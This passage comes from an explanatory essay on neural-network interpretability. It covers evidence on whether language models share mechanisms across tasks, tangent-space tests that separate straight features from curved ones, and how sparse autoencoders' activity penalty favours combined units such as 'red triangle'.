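Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace numbers at specified positions in a list but failed at the same task with words. These failures may mean that the model uses separate mechanisms for what should be one skill, but a shared mechanism could also fail if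 unfamiliar inputs disrupt it. Correct behaviour in a later model doesn't show that its mechanisms have become unified either, since the trained skull network produced the right output without unified mechanisms.

### When a feature has no single direction

So far, each feature has had a fixed direction, even if other features overlapped with it. Some features have no single direction because they are curved. A model might place the days of the week around a circle, for example. If the day corresponds to the angle *θ*, then

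activation = (cos *θ*, sin *θ*)

direction in which it moves as the day changes = (−sin *θ*, cos *θ*)

The direction of movement depends on the current day and is always perpendicular to the activation. By contrast, if a model represents "France" as a straight feature, along one direction, a stronger signal moves the activation further in that direction.

Mackey and colleagues used this difference to separate straight features from curved ones. They estimated the tangent space at each activation, which is the set of directions the activation could move in if the input changed slightly. The part of the activation inside the tangent space should come mainly from straight features, and the part perpendicular to it mainly from curved ones.

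The first test used a small network that performed two tasks. It added numbers modulo 53 using two circles, and it reproduced eight numbers, which it represented along straight directions. Keeping only the tangent part of the activation preserved reproduction but reduced addition to chance, while keeping only the perpendicular part preserved addition but ruined reproduction.

The researchers then split the activations of Qwen-2.5 7B, OLMo-2 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B in the same way. They tried to read the expected words from each part using the J-lens, which estimates how an activation will affect the model's later output. In all three models, the tangent part alone gave better readings than the full activation on tasks involving translation, typing errors and word associations. On poetry, the two did about equally well.

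Intermediate results in arithmetic were an exception in two of the models. In OLMo, the perpendicular part gave better readings than the full activation, while in LLaMA both parts gave worse readings than the full activation. Curved features therefore seem to matter for arithmetic in these two models, but in Qwen the tangent part was better even for arithmetic.

These results suggest that most of the readable information lies along straight directions. But the J-lens applies the same linear map to every activation at a given layer, so it may be better at reading straight features than curved ones. Mackey and colleagues also call the split a heuristic, because the tangent space can capture part of a curved feature.

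A curved feature can still be factorised. The circle of days stays in one plane, and the rest of the activation can store other features in other dimensions. A more serious problem arises if one feature sets the direction of another. Suppose that *a* is the strength of a signal and *b* is an angle:

activation = (*a* cos *b*, *a* sin *b*)

Increasing *a* moves the activation along (1, 0) when *b* = 0° and along (0, 1) when *b* = 90°. The two features share the plane and *a* has no fixed direction, so this is not a factorised code. Yet the activation can move in any direction within the plane, so it lies entirely in its own tangent space. The tangent test can therefore classify an activation as straight even if the direction for *a* changes with context. To detect that change, researchers have to compare the effect of *a* at different values of *b*, as the parallelism score does.

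### One unit for "red triangle"

Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs another network's activations from a large set of units. It learns a direction for each unit and tries to reconstruct every activation with only a few units active. In simplified form, its training minimises

reconstruction error + *λ* × activity of the units

where *λ* sets the importance of keeping activity low. People can then label each unit by looking at the inputs that activate it.

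The second term, the activity penalty, can hide a factorised representation. Suppose a network represents "red" and "triangle" as perpendicular vectors of length 1. An autoencoder with a unit for each must set both to 1, for a total activity of 2. A single "red triangle" unit, with its direction halfway between them, reconstructs the activation just as well with an activity of only √2, or about 1.41. With three colours and four shapes, the autoencoder would need 12 combined units instead of seven separate ones. But the penalty depends on total activity rather than the number of units, so training favours the combined units even though the network's representation is perfectly factorised.

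*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) credits this point to Wattenberg and Viégas. It also describes evidence from Leask and colleagues (2025) that many units in real autoencoders are mixtures of a smaller set of more basic ones. A related problem is that a general unit can develop gaps. For example, a unit for numbers may stop responding to dates once the autoencoder has a unit for dates.

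Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, show that combined units are less useful when features vary in strength. A "red triangle" unit has a fixed ratio of red to triangle, so it can't exactly reconstruct an activation with twice as much of one as the other. Assuming that basic features exist and vary richly enough, they prove that no other set of units can describe every activation exactly with fewer active at a time than the basic features. A set with fewer units in total would sometimes need at least twice as many active. Features that are either absent or present at one fixed strength don't satisfy the assumption, so combined units can still be a problem for them.

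The theory also predicts that larger autoencoders will find more of the basic features, starting with the most common, if researchers allow a suitable number of active units. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 units. About 70% of the features found with roughly 4,000 units had matches at every larger size. When two autoencoders were trained on different kinds of text, 26% to 59% of features matched. A unit that recurs across autoencoders could still represent a combination of basic features, if that combination is common enough.

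The tests on known hierarchies (word prefixes, geography and species) give more direct evidence. Autoencoders with about 65,000 or 131,000 units were the best at finding concepts at every level. Some broad concepts disappeared as the number of units grew, then returned at larger sizes. So if a medium-sized autoencoder has no unit for "red", that is weak evidence that the model does not represent red separately.

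Another remedy is to specify the concepts in advance, as *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) proposes. "Red" and "triangle" then get their own units, but researchers must know which concepts to look for. Studying neurons directly would also avoid the autoencoder's bias towards combinations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons provide as sparse a description as autoencoder units. But a neuron can also respond to a combination, as the Othello rule for A4, B4 and C4 shows.

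Even good features may not combine to give the meaning of a text. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that sets of active features combined as expected for synthetic inputs in a toy model, but in natural text, how much the meaning changed did not match how much the set of active features changed. The mismatch might come from flaws in the autoencoders, or the model might represent the text in a way that a list of active features can't capture.

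Researchers can avoid this ambiguity if they can vary colour and shape themselves. They can average the activations for red objects of every shape, as functional ANOVA does, to isolate the contribution of red, whether or not an autoencoder has a unit for red.
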